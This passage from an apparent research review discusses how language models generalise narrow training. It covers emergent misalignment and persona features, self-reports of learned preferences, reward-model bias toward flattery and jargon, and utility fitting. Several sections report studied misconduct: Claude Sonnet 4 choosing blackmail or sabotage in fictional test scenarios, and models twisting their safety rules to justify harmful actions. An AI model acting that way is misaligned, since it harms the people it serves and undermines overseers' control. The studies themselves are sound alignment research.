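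Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models. They then searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf looked for a persona in the model before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same reply twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the reply was the same, any difference in the activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. These differences were similar across four unrelated subjects.

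Removing these differences from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing a random part of the same size had no effect. Adding the differences to a model without the harmful training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so it doesn't show that the persona is specifically responsible for misalignment spreading beyond that advice.

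### How far the training spreads

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that a fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less evil the further a question was from the fine-tuning data. They used 822 questions that allow a harmful answer and measured distance in the original model's activations. The average rank correlation between distance and how evil the answers were was −0.73. When they instead instructed a model to play an evil persona, distance made no difference. This suggests that fine-tuning did not switch the model to an evil persona altogether, since that should have made its answers worse everywhere.

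The format of the training data also mattered. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Misalignment fell by about half on average in these and similar comparisons. They also found that the change in activations after training on insecure code had almost nothing in common with the change after training on medical advice. Subtracting the insecure-code change from the model trained on medical advice made its answers worse.

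These results count against the model having learned a single principle such as "harm the user", which should apply whatever the format of the request. They don't rule out personas, because a persona could be present throughout the model but become active mainly in contexts like the training data. The measure of evil is also rough, since an AI model's scores for the answers correlated only moderately (0.6) with a human reader's.

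Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how a behaviour's frequency in the training subject relates to its frequency in another subject. They fitted the formula

Φ⁻¹(*p*_other) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(*p*_trained).

Each *p* is the proportion of answers that show the behaviour. Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. The slope β measures how strongly the behaviour spreads. For each pair of subjects, the results from five quite different models fell close to one line.

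Training only some of the layers changed the slope. For unsafe answers, β from medical to do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. If α were −1 in both cases, a model that gave unsafe medical answers 84 per cent of the time would give unsafe do-it-yourself answers 36 per cent of the time in the first case and 26 per cent in the second. By contrast, flattery was about as common in new subjects as in the training subject, whichever layers they trained. Flattery therefore looks more like the product of one general standard than unsafe advice does, although it could also be a single habit that suits almost any conversation.

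A model's earlier training also affects how widely the effects of narrow training spread. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers fine-tuned a model only on prompts that began with a particular piece of text. The effects spread more widely when earlier training had made the model's persona after that text more like its default persona.

### Teaching a standard and asking for it back

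In all these experiments, researchers have to guess what standard the model learned. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this by making up the standards themselves. They invented 100 agents, each of which makes one type of choice. The agent Macbeth, for example, only ever chooses between flats. The two options always differ on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the agent takes the option with the higher score on

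ω₁*o*₁ + ω₂*o*₂ + ω₃*o*₃ + ω₄*o*₄ + ω₅*o*₅.

Here *o*₁ to *o*₅ are the option's ratings on the five attributes, and ω₁ to ω₅ are weights drawn at random between −100 and 100. Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and natural light a weight of −40. On these two attributes, a flat rated 0.9 for height and 0.5 for light scores 52, while one rated 0.4 and 0.1 scores 28. If the flats are otherwise equal, he chooses the first.

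The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each agent. The training data never included the weights. The researchers then measured how well the models could report those weights.

1. They asked the model to make 50 new choices for each agent, and used logistic regression to estimate the weights that best explained those choices.
2. In separate conversations, they asked the model to imagine making such a choice and to report only how heavily it weighed each attribute. They averaged ten reports for each agent.
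3. They calculated the correlation between the reported weights and the estimated ones across all the agents.

The comparison uses the weights behind the model's actual choices, not the intended ones, so a model that had learned the wrong weights but described them correctly would still score well.

| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Intended weights and weights behind the choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
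| Reported weights and weights behind the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports by the original model, before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after training in accurate reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The third row shows that the models weren't just guessing what people usually want from a flat. But a correlation of 0.54 means that GPT-4o's reports account for only about 29 per cent of the variation in its weights. For the last row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the agents and tested them on the other half. This training also improved the models' reports of preferences they had before the experiment.

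In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues had already found that models fine-tuned to make risky or cautious choices could describe themselves as risk-seeking or cautious. A persona could explain that result, because text by and about gamblers contains both risky choices and words for them. It explains Plunkett and colleagues' result less well, because no familiar character loves high ceilings but dislikes natural light. However, each set of weights covers only one type of choice, so the models learned 100 separate standards and never had to apply any of them to another type.

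### How far to trust the reports

*Looking Inward* (2024) reports that a model can learn to predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same data can. This suggests that the model uses information about itself that the other model lacks. Plunkett and colleagues point out that a model could do this by working out its answer internally and describing it, without access to the reasons for that answer.

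Without special training, models' explanations often leave out what matters. *Self-CTRL* (2026) found that a Llama model gave vague rules for its own behaviour, which never included the specifics that appeared after it was trained to explain itself. The study counts an explanation as useful only if it helps someone predict behaviour they couldn't already predict. This is a demanding standard because a predictor given no explanation was right about 73 per cent of the time. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models that reasoned in writing sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" before a misaligned answer, but often did not.

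*Introspective Coupling* (2026) gives some reason to expect improvement. In the study, researchers trained a model to explain some of its behaviours while other training changed different ones. The model could then explain the changed behaviours accurately, although it had seen no explanations of them.

### Examples, rules and reasons

Developers can also state a principle outright. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, an AI model judges answers by a list of written principles, and its judgements replace human feedback in training. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu, Bai and colleagues replaced the list with one principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models they trained generalised from it, becoming harmless assistants that expressed no interest in power. More detailed principles still gave better control over specific harms.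 *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that a model has to work out what "good for humanity" means from its training data. The short principle therefore works only because the model has already learned a great deal about what people consider good.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared training on good behaviour with training on the reasons for it. It used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional scenarios where this would help it reach a goal. The table shows the average rate of such choices across three test scenarios. A token is a word or part of a word.

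| Additional training | Tokens | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of declining to misbehave in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the best evidence of a general standard, because in those examples the model only advises a person who faces the dilemma, while in the test the model itself has to act. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasons. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely, which may have improved the answers in other ways. Without this step, the rate was 19 per cent.

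*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that reasons also help in much smaller models and with simpler behaviours, such as putting the final answer in a box.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, came closer to testing how a model chooses between valid options. They trained two copies of a small Llama model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One copy's documents explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other's by a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical statements of the preferences. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

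The cheese examples fitted both standards equally well, so the documents must have determined which one the model extended to new subjects. The documents alone had a weaker effect. The experiment shows that a model can use a stated standard to make choices in cases unlike its training examples, not just recite it. The researchers supplied the standard, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can form one by itself.

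Li, Wichers and colleagues also compared three sets of written principles. The first contained five bare rules, the second added the reasons for them, and the third instead added many sub-rules, making it about as long as the second. Both additions reduced misbehaviour. They also reduced cases in which a model cited its own safety rules in its reasoning but twisted them to justify a harmful action. In one model, these cases fell from 20 per cent to 2 per cent with reasons and to 12 per cent with sub-rules.

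*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trained models to reason about whatever principles they are given. On principles not included in the training, their answers won 82.5 to 94.7 per cent of pairwise comparisons against models that only had the principles in their instructions. The trained models learned to apply principles that someone else provides, which doesn't require them to hold those principles themselves.

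It is also unclear how long these effects last. Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvement from training on documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the effects of such documents tended to disappear after training in reasoning. The two studies used different models and documents, which may explain the difference. In *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, a study of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, fine-tuning on conversations instilled traits that carried over to unfamiliar situations.

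### A new principle or a familiar character

The main objection to treating broad transfer as evidence of a general principle is that fine-tuning may only select a character the model already knows. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) summarises the view that a model learns to simulate many personas in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. On this view, narrow training has broad effects whenever it changes that persona's traits.

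Much of the evidence fits the idea that narrow training brings out a persona the model already has. Nadaf found the persona before the harmful fine-tuning, but the model had already been trained as an assistant, so it is unclear where the persona came from. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all the misalignment caused by insecure code with about 120 examples of secure code, and examples of correct health advice worked almost as well. Such a quick reversal is easier to explain if the model is returning to a persona it already has than if it is unlearning a principle it has built.

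A standard that a model adopts as part of a persona could still meet the four tests for a principle, but it would hardly count as emergent, because the model learned it from the pretraining text.

Looking for side effects is one way to separate the two explanations. A character has many traits, whereas a principle should affect only the choices it bears on. If a model trained to prefer simple explanations has learned only that principle, it shouldn't also become more polite or start writing like a physicist.

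Researchers could also teach a model a standard that no familiar character follows. For example, they could fine-tune it to choose the option whose second-worst attribute is best, using only flats and loans, and then test it on holidays and medical treatments. The test should include cases in which most people would prefer an option the standard rejects. Success would be hard to attribute to a persona. Plunkett and colleagues' random weights are unfamiliar enough for this test, but each set would have to apply to several kinds of choice.

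A more expensive test would remove the characters from pretraining by training a new model without the documents that Vetter and colleagues' method identifies. If that model still became broadly misaligned after learning to write insecure code, the villains in those documents could not be the explanation. A conclusive result would be difficult to get, however, because a model might infer a missing character from other documents, as Treutlein and colleagues' models could infer a city that no training document named.

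## Which valid answer models prefer

In fine-tuning experiments, researchers teach a model something and then test how far the model generalizes it. Researchers can also give a model a problem with several acceptable answers, without further training, and record which answer it chooses. The model could reach the same answer by applying a principle, following a surface cue or imitating people's usual choices.

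### Simple explanations in an invented world

Occam's razor is the principle that, other things being equal, simpler theories are better. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) tested whether language models follow it when they have to come up with explanations themselves. Each question describes a small world in which kinds such as "dalpists" and "rompuses" form a family tree. It then lists observations and asks for hypotheses that explain all of them. Because the kinds are invented, a model can't have read the answers anywhere.

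In one question, rompuses, sarpers and gergits are all dalpists. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper, and Jerry is a dalpist. The observations are that all three are "rainy". The single hypothesis "dalpists are rainy" explains this. So do three separate hypotheses, that rompuses are rainy, that sarpers are rainy and that Jerry is rainy. Both answers are valid, but the second needs three assumptions instead of one.

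Sun and Saparov measured two kinds of accuracy. *Weak accuracy* is the share of answers that explain every observation, and *strong accuracy* is the share that exactly match the simplest set of hypotheses. They also gave each valid answer a quality score,

*q*(*H*) = (average uses per hypothesis in *H*) / (average uses per hypothesis in *H*\*).

*H* is the model's set of hypotheses and *H*\* is the simplest set. Each appearance of a hypothesis in a proof of an observation counts as one use. "Dalpists are rainy" has three uses, while each of the three separate hypotheses has one, so the longer answer scores 1/3. In Sun and Saparov's example, the model's answer has five hypotheses with ten uses in total, an average of two, while the simplest set has three hypotheses with nine uses, an average of three. The answer therefore scores 2/3, or 0.67. An answer that leaves any observation unexplained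 scores 0.

The score doesn't penalize some unnecessary assumptions. Suppose a model answers that all dalpists are "frompors" and that all frompors are rainy. Each hypothesis appears in all three proofs, so this answer gets a perfect score of 1 even though the step through frompors is unnecessary. Strong accuracy would count it as wrong.

To check the score against human judgement, Sun and Saparov asked three people with graduate degrees in science or engineering to pick the best of three hypotheses for each of 100 questions. The score matched the majority's choice 79 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for a rule based only on length and 33 per cent for guessing. Sun and Saparov told the judges to favour concise hypotheses, so the result shows that the score measures conciseness fairly well, but not that people would favour concise hypotheses without being told to.

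### Valid answers that aren't the simplest

On the easiest questions, which had a one-level tree and a single missing hypothesis, all the models scored above 80 per cent on both kinds of accuracy.

Accuracy fell quickly when questions had several missing hypotheses. Between one level and two, every model except GPT-4o dropped from above 80 per cent to below 50 per cent, although the average number of hypotheses needed rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. With four levels, the average question had about 47 background facts and needed between six and seven hypotheses. Every model still explained all the observations at least 20 per cent of the time, but strong accuracy and quality were extremely low.

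In one of these poor explanations, a model correctly answered that every gomper is rainy, then added that every dropant is rainy, which already followed because the question stated that dropants are gompers. Other models repeated an observation as its own explanation, which is technically valid but explains nothing else.

Worked examples helped only when they resembled the test. Sun and Saparov put eight solved questions in the prompt. When the examples had trees of the same height as the test question, strong accuracy and quality improved for trees with three or four levels. When the examples had one level and one hypothesis, neither improved significantly. A model that had learned to "explain as much as possible with as little as possible" from the easy examples should have done better on the hard questions. Fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-4B, on similar questions raised strong accuracy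 by 11 percentage points for trees with one level, but by only 1.5 points for trees with four.

A revised version of the study includes o3 and GPT-5.4, OpenAI models trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Both did consistently better than the older Llama-3-70B. Their weak accuracy was often almost perfect on shallow trees, but their strong accuracy was noticeably lower and fell faster as the trees grew. The models differ in many ways besides reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Still, the gap between weak and strong accuracy is what one would expect from training that rewards only correct answers.

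It is hard to tell whether the models lacked a preference for simplicity or just couldn't find the simplest answer. The study's sample prompts call for hypotheses that explain all the observations, but they don't mention simplicity. A person who values short proofs may still write a long one when the short one is hard to find. Giving models the same ready-made options that the human judges received would help separate the two explanations, because the models would only have to recognise the simplest hypothesis, not search for it.

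### Cues that reward models favour

When developers train a language model with a reward model, the reward model acts as the standard of quality. It learns its scores, written *W*(*Q*, *R*) for an answer *R* to a question *Q*, from people's choices using the formula

P(*R*₁ preferred to *R*₂) = σ(*W*(*Q*, *R*₁) − *W*(*Q*, *R*₂)).

Here σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. If one answer scores one point higher than another, the formula predicts that people will prefer it about 73 per cent of the time. The formula does not specify what the score should depend on.

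*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five surface cues one at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each cue, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to add more of it. To add jargon, for example, it turned "exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure" into a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Rewriting can change other things too, so the model then rewrote the result without the cue, and the study compared the two rewritten versions. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference.

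The researchers tested four reward models trained on the same collection of human preferences. On average, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 per cent of the pairs, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. They disagreed least on the pairs that tested lists, which both people and the models preferred.

Similar overall rates can hide disagreement on individual pairs. The reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, but disagreed with them on about 40 per cent of the pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked three general-purpose language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to judge the pairs. They chose the flattering answer roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people.

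On average across the five cues, a strong reward model tended to choose answers with more of the cue (a correlation of +0.36), while people had a slight tendency to choose answers with less of it (−0.12).

The training data partly explain this. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer used list formatting, people had chosen that answer 65.5 per cent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 per cent. Even such weak patterns can be worth learning. Suppose a rule for following a cue takes 20 bits, as in the earlier example about explanations. Preferring lists would save about 0.07 bits per choice and recover those 20 bits after roughly 280 choices between a list and plain prose. Preferring jargon would save less than 0.006 bits per choice and recover them after about 3,600 choices.

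Bharadwaj and colleagues counted which answer scored higher, not by how much, so their results don't show how strongly the reward models rely on these cues. If two answers differ only in jargon, a reward model that gives jargon a tiny positive weight will choose the answer with jargon every time, even if the gap is 0.01 points and the formula gives that answer only a 50.25 per cent probability of being preferred. Jargon might not affect the same model's choice when one answer is clearly more accurate. Measuring a cue's strength would require adding it to answers that are worse by known amounts and finding the point at which the reward model switches to the better answer.

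### Training a cue away

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models. They added a cue to rejected answers from the training data and trained the reward models to prefer the original chosen answers to the altered ones. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, though the effect varied by cue, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed.

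| Cue | What the rewriting adds | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | Many broad claims in place of a few specific ones | −22.8 |
| Jargon | Unnecessary technical terms | −17.1 |
| Length | Redundant phrases | −3.4 |
| Flattery | Praise for the user and the question | +3.8 |
| Structure | A numbered or bulleted list | +4.7 |

The last two rows got worse because the training overcorrected. The reward models had rated lists about as favorably as people did, and the new examples trained them to rate lists lower. This looks more like replacing one surface rule with its opposite than like learning when a list helps the reader. Correcting cues one by one also requires someone to think of each cue first.

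### Putting the criteria into words

Another approach is to start with the choices and work out which criteria explain them. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed Anthropic's Constitutional AI method. They started with judgements and looked for a short list of principles, or constitution, from which a language model could reproduce them. They wanted the constitution *c* that gives

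the highest agreement(*p*ₒ, *p*_M(*c*)), with at most *n* principles in *c*.

*p*ₒ stands for the original choices, and *p*_M(*c*) for the choices a language model *M* makes when it follows *c*. This is a form of compression, like the first message Alice sends to Bob.

1. A language model looks at each pair of answers and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
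2. The program groups similar principles together.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to all the pairs, and the program counts how often it gives the right choice, gives the wrong one or doesn't apply.
5. The program keeps the principles that help most and discards those that apply to too few pairs.

Findeis and colleagues tested the method on human choices between answers, using 65 pairs to find the constitution's principles and another 65 to test them. GPT-4o matched people's choices about as well with the constitution as without it. This is a weak test of the constitution, because GPT-4o already tends to agree with people. The researchers therefore reversed every choice, marking the answer people had rejected as the preferred one. GPT-4o then agreed with 66 per cent of the reversed choices when given a constitution, compared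 with 27 per cent without one.

GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance on the reversed choices, even with GPT-4o's constitutions. The principles therefore don't fully describe the choices, because the model reading them has to supply much of their meaning. The same is true of Kundu and colleagues' single principle about what is best for humanity. Findeis and colleagues also acknowledge that a constitution loses information and that different constitutions can fit the same choices.

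In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) represented each answer as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, then subtracted one answer's list from the other's. They trained a sparse autoencoder to break these differences down into 32 features, of which only about four were active for each pair on average. A language model then described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how much the feature changed an answer's chance of winning with length held constant.

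Across seven collections of human preferences, these few features achieved on average 67 per cent of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. In one collection, some people had also explained why they chose an answer. Their explanations matched at least one active feature in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for randomly chosen inactive features. A short list of describable features can therefore account for most of what a reward model predicts, at least for questions without an objectively correct answer, since Movva and colleagues removed mathematics and coding questions from the data.

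People liked some features in one collection and disliked them in another. Reddit users liked informal language and jokes, while people who rated answers for a collection called PRISM disliked them. On LMArena, a website where visitors vote on anonymous models' answers, an answer that refused a request was 31 percentage points less likely to win. In another collection, people preferred answers that refused violent or illegal requests. A reward model trained on a mixture of these collections may learn a compromise that matches none of the groups' preferences.

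### A feature that stands in for a standard

Movva and colleagues found that answers emphasising environmental sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win in a dataset called Community Alignment. That description is misleading, because the raters seem to have been applying a general standard, relevance, rather than objecting to environmentalism. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the question. In addition, 75 per cent of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

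A reward model trained on these choices could learn either "prefer relevant answers" or "avoid sustainability", and both rules would fit most of the data. The two rules conflict on questions such as how to heat a house with lower emissions, where a relevant answer has to discuss sustainability. The original data had too few of these conflict cases to determine which rule the reward model would learn.

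Descriptions of features inside reward models have a similar weakness. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes features associated with human preference, including one for analytical content about calculations or programming and one for ethical considerations such as privacy. These features are closer to topics than to standards for judging answers. Both a well-written and a badly written answer about privacy could activate the second feature.

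The criteria also vary between people. In Community Alignment, the most divisive feature was the use of paragraphs instead of bulleted lists. Most raters preferred lists, but Movva and colleagues estimated that 18 per cent preferred paragraphs. Adjusting for this preference slightly improved predictions of individual raters' choices. But *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that people's ratings gave a poor estimate of how much weight each person put on different features, and that improving the general prediction method helped more with ranking answers than adding personal information did. If people's weights are this hard to recover from their choices, a reward model trained on everyone's choices together can at best learn an average.

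### Fitting a utility function to choices

Researchers use all these methods to find which features explain a set of choices. A separate question is whether a model's choices are consistent enough for any single standard to explain them. Economists answer this kind of question with a *utility function*, which gives every outcome a number so that the chooser always prefers the outcome with the higher number. Such a function cannot exist if the preferences form a cycle, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea.

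In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted utility functions to the choices of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed the models two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked which one they would prefer. They generally asked each question ten times and presented each pair in both orders.

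A model doesn't always give the same reply, so the researchers used a *Thurstonian model*, which treats the utility of each outcome as slightly random. Every time the model compares two outcomes, each outcome's utility comes from a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ². The model picks whichever is higher at that moment. The difference between two independent bell curves is also a bell curve, with a mean of μ(*x*) − μ(*y*) and a variance of σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*), so

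P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))).

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given number. Suppose the means of two outcomes are one unit apart and each variance is 1. The fraction is then 1/√2, or about 0.71, and Φ(0.71) is about 0.76, so the model should choose the better outcome about 76 per cent of the time.

The fit is informative because the formula predicts choices that the researchers haven't observed. Suppose a model chooses a holiday over a bicycle 76 per cent of the time, and the bicycle over an umbrella just as often. If all the variances are 1, the means in each pair are one unit apart, so the holiday's mean is two units above the umbrella's. The formula then predicts that the model will choose the holiday over the umbrella about 92 per cent of the time. With 500 outcomes, the Thurstonian model describes all 124,750 pairs using 500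 means and 500 variances. If it predicts new choices well, it meets the test of compact description much better than a list of separate answers would.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improved as models grew larger and more capable. Preference cycles also became rarer, and in the largest models they appeared in less than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes. A model that chose at random but always repeated its first answer would form cycles in a quarter of them. They conclude that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense.

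The fitted utilities also predicted some of the models' answers to open questions, such as which painting from a museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility slightly more than 60 per cent of the time, which leaves many of their answers unexplained.

### What the order of the options does

A standard should give the same result whichever option comes first. Mazeika and colleagues report that when a model had no strong preference, its choice often depended on the order. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option had that letter. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both when it was $1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet similarly tended to answer "B".

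They argue that always answering "A" is a way to express indifference when the question doesn't allow a tie. As evidence, they show that the utility function fits better for many models when answers are averaged over the two orders, which turns constant "A" answers into a 50–50 split.

But a bias towards one letter would produce the same pattern. Suppose GPT-4o prefers the car to $3,000 by 0.2 units, and the letter A adds 0.5 units to whichever option has it. The car leads by 0.7 when it is A, and the money leads by 0.3 when it is A, so the model answers "A" both times even though it slightly prefers the car. If it prefers $10,000 to the car by 1.5 units, the letter's effect is too small to change the choice. Averaging removes the bias in this example too, so the better fit doesn't show that the model was indifferent. In ordinary use a question has only one order, and the letter would decide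 the close cases.

Mazeika and colleagues also varied the language, punctuation, phrasing and option labels, and put the questions after long extracts of software code. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities from the different versions correlated strongly, which is good evidence that the rankings aren't just noise from the wording. However, the outcomes range from receiving $10 to an asteroid devastating the Earth. With differences that large, the utilities from two versions can correlate strongly even if many pairs of similarly valued outcomes are ordered differently.

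Close pairs matter most for the study's best-known results, which concern how models trade one good against another. The researchers fitted the curve

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

to the utility of *N* units of a good, such as *N* lives saved in a particular country. They then calculated how many units of one good have the same utility as one unit of another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. They note that the same model may deny any such preference if asked directly.

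This calculation can turn a slight preference into a large ratio. If two goods have the same *a* but their values of *b* differ by *d*, the exchange rate is e^(*d*/*a*). With *a* = 0.2, a difference of 0.46 gives a rate of ten to one. Yet with variances of 1, a model with that difference would choose one life in Japan over one in the United States only about 63 per cent of the time. These values are illustrative, but they show why a large exchange rate needs checking against the original choices and against different wordings.

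### Consistency without a principle

Perfectly consistent choices can have many causes. If a model always preferred the outcome with the longer description, or the one people praise more often online, its choices would never form a cycle and a utility function would fit them perfectly. The fit shows that one number per outcome can summarise the choices, but that number could measure a principle, a surface cue or popularity.

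Two of Mazeika and colleagues' results fit imitation well. Larger models had more similar utilities, even when different companies had built them, and the researchers suggest overlapping training text as the likely reason. They also asked one Llama model to answer as various American politicians. The utilities it gave as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those it gave as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and 0.13 with those it gave as Donald Trump. If one model can produce such different rankings on request, its default ranking may belong to the assistant persona its developers trained.

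A model could learn a real standard by imitating people who hold it, but imitation and principle lead to different choices where people tend to choose badly. Findeis and colleagues cite research in which raters sometimes favoured assertive answers over truthful ones. A tester could collect pairs of correct answers in which most people prefer the confident one and specialists prefer the more general one. A model that mainly predicts popular choices should choose the confident answer.

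Sun and Saparov's 100 questions for human judges already contain a small test of length against simplicity. Their quality score picked the judges' favourite in 79 questions, and the length rule did so in 51. So in at least 28 questions, the score and the judges agreed on a hypothesis that the length rule would not have picked. A model that chose by length would get all of these wrong, while one that preferred fewer assumptions should get most of them right, even if both had looked consistent on the other questions.

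## Whether models can judge research ideas

In Sun and Saparov's invented worlds, the researchers could work out the simplest explanation and check a model's answer against it. *Research taste*, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing before anyone knows the results, can't be checked this way. No fact settles which of two untested ideas is better, and researchers who pursue one seldom find out what the other would have led to.

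Testing or training this ability in a model therefore requires a substitute for the right answer. Researchers have used citation counts, journal decisions, expert ratings and the papers a field later published. Models do well on some of these measures and badly on others.

### A judge trained on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define a paper's potential impact as the number of citations it is expected to receive over all future years. They took 2.1 million papers from the preprint server arXiv and paired those from the same subfield and about the same date. They kept a pair if one paper had at least eight more citations than the other and the gap was at least 30 per cent of the higher count. A pair with 20 and 12 citations would qualify, but one with 100 and 75 would not. This left 720,341 pairs, 83 per cent of them from physics.

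They then trained several open models by reinforcement learning, mainly from Alibaba's Qwen family. The model reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, reasons in writing, and names the one it expects to have more citations. It does this eight times for each pair, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then compares each answer with the whole group:

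advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If six of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about 0.58, and each wrong one −1.73. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that pair.

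The reward depends only on which paper the model chooses, so the model has to develop its own reasons. In one example, it chose a paper on an optimisation algorithm over one on generating training data, partly because it predicted that the algorithm would stay relevant for longer. This reason sounds like a general standard, but training would have rewarded the same choice for any reason.

Tong and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 pairs of papers kept out of training. The citation gap in these pairs was wider, at least 32 citations and at least half the higher count. A Qwen model with 30 billion weights improved from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent, and one with 4 billion from 58.1 to 77.3 per cent. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model without this training, scored 81.6 per cent.

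### Why guessing scores 25 per cent

Language models often choose an option because of its position. GPT-4o, for example, answered "A" whether A was the car or the money. Tong and colleagues therefore showed the model each pair of papers in both orders and counted a pair as correct only if the model picked the right paper both times. A model that guesses at random is right half the time in each order, so it gets both right a quarter of the time.

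A model that ignores the papers and answers "A" with probability *p* scores *p*(1 − *p*). This is at most 25 per cent, when *p* is one half, and zero if the model always answers "A". The smallest Qwen model scored 5.3 per cent before training, which is what it would get by giving the same letter about 94 per cent of the time. Answers in the wrong format would also lower the score. The model's rise to 61.9 per cent after training must therefore come partly from giving usable, consistent answers.

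Some of the larger models' improvement could have the same cause. Suppose a model judges 80 per cent of pairs correctly when their order doesn't affect its answer, but the order does affect it on 15 per cent of pairs. The model scores 68 per cent, which is 80 per cent of the remaining 85. If training removes the effect of order and changes nothing else, the score rises to 80 per cent. The 30-billion-weight model's gain of 13 points could therefore come from better judgement, greater consistency or both, and the score alone doesn't show which.

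### Later papers, other fields and other measures

Tong and colleagues also tested whether the learned judgement carries over to cases unlike the training data. The table shows results for the Qwen model with 30 billion weights. For the rows on mathematics, physics and other subjects, they trained a separate copy of the model on computer science alone.

| Test | Before training | After training |
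|---|---|---|
| Papers from 2025, later than any in the training data | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Mathematics | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Physics | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Other subjects, such as economics and statistics | 63.9% | 71.2% |
| Biology preprints, after training on all the arXiv fields | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Peer-review scores instead of citations | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention instead of citations | 78.1% | 86.3% |

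Training raised the model's score from 69.6 to 81.4 per cent on papers published after the original Qwen model was released, so the model had not simply memorised which papers became famous.

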